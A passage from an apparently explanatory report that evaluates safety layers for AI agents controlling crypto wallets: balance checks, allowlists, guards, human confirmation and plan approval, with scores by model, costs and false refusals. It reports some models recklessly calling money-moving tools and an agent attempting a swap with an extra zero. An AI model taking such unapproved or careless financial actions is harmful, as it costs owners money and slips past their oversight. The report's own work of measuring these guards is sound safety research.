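The same layer added more than 70 points for two of the models and about three for Gemini, which declined to use a money-moving tool on 46 of the 60 prompts even without it. The GPT-5 nano result is unreliable because only 19 prompts produced a result with the layer and many of those sessions ran out of time.

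Yin concludes that a test on one model can make a safety layer look almost as good or as bad as the tester likes, and the results support this. A developer could show a large improvement by choosing a reckless model for the comparison. For an owner choosing a system, the score with the layer is more useful than the improvement. Gemini was cautious but still scored much lower with the layer than Claude or MiniMax.

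The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit for the reckless models. Without the layer, the test stopped as soon as the model tried to call a tool that moves money. It never ran the tool or showed the model an error, though some of those calls would have failed harmlessly. With the layer, the model could continue, and a preview often counted as a pass. Much of the gain may therefore come from the preview step alone.

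When Yin turned off either the balance check or the check for transactions that never reached the chain, the scores of the three models with full results changed by less than four points. In separate tests of the code, turning off any one of five other checks cut the number of passes from 20 out of 20 to between zero and eight. Yin wrote both the checks and those tests, so the tests show only that each check works on the cases it was written for.

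### Delay, refused trades and lost autonomy

The automatic checks are fast. Ghosh's guard took a median of 0.16 seconds per decision on a local copy of the chain, though a remote connection would take longer. Its conditions used a median of about 41,000 extra units of gas, raising the typical total from 90,000 to 131,000. With ether at $2,500, the extra gas costs 10 cents at 1 gwei per unit and about $3 at 30 gwei. A $3 fee is small for a swap of 5,000 USDC but large for a payment of 5 USDC.

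Blocking harmless transactions is a bigger drawback. In the tests, the allowlist blocked 20 of the 120 harmless scenarios because they used exchanges that weren't on the list. The full guard blocked three, all swaps of more than $100,000 that cost less than the 3% limit but might have exceeded it at the least favourable price.

The guard refused transactions more often over longer periods. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions, and the guard refused 17 of the 200. Four of those refusals were correct, because the agent had tried to withdraw more than it held. Nine happened because ordinary fees and price impact had used up the $5,000 budget. When the pools' prices drifted away from the guard's fixed reference prices, the guard refused 45 of 200. It also refuses every transfer to another chain unless the owner makes an exception, because money leaves the wallet and nothing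 comes back immediately.

Human confirmation is the least convenient check for users, who use an agent to avoid doing the work themselves. It can also make a trade worse. Uniswap advises fetching a new quote after 30 seconds, so if the user takes five minutes to answer, the agent has to get another price and perhaps ask again. Nearly a third of the scheduled purchases in Yin's record paused for the user's decision. Some of those pauses may have prevented a loss, but at that rate the user would have to step in about every third day for a daily purchase.

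An owner can ask for confirmation only above a certain amount. A $1,000 threshold would send the faulty swap to the owner for approval but let the intended one through automatically. Another compromise is to approve a plan once. Cobo's app shows the owner what the agent wants to do, its proposed steps, the contracts it may call, its limits per transaction and per day, and how long the permission lasts. The agent then works without further questions until the permission expires or the owner revokes it. If the limits allow trades of 5,000 USDC, the swap with the extra zero goes through without the owner seeing it.
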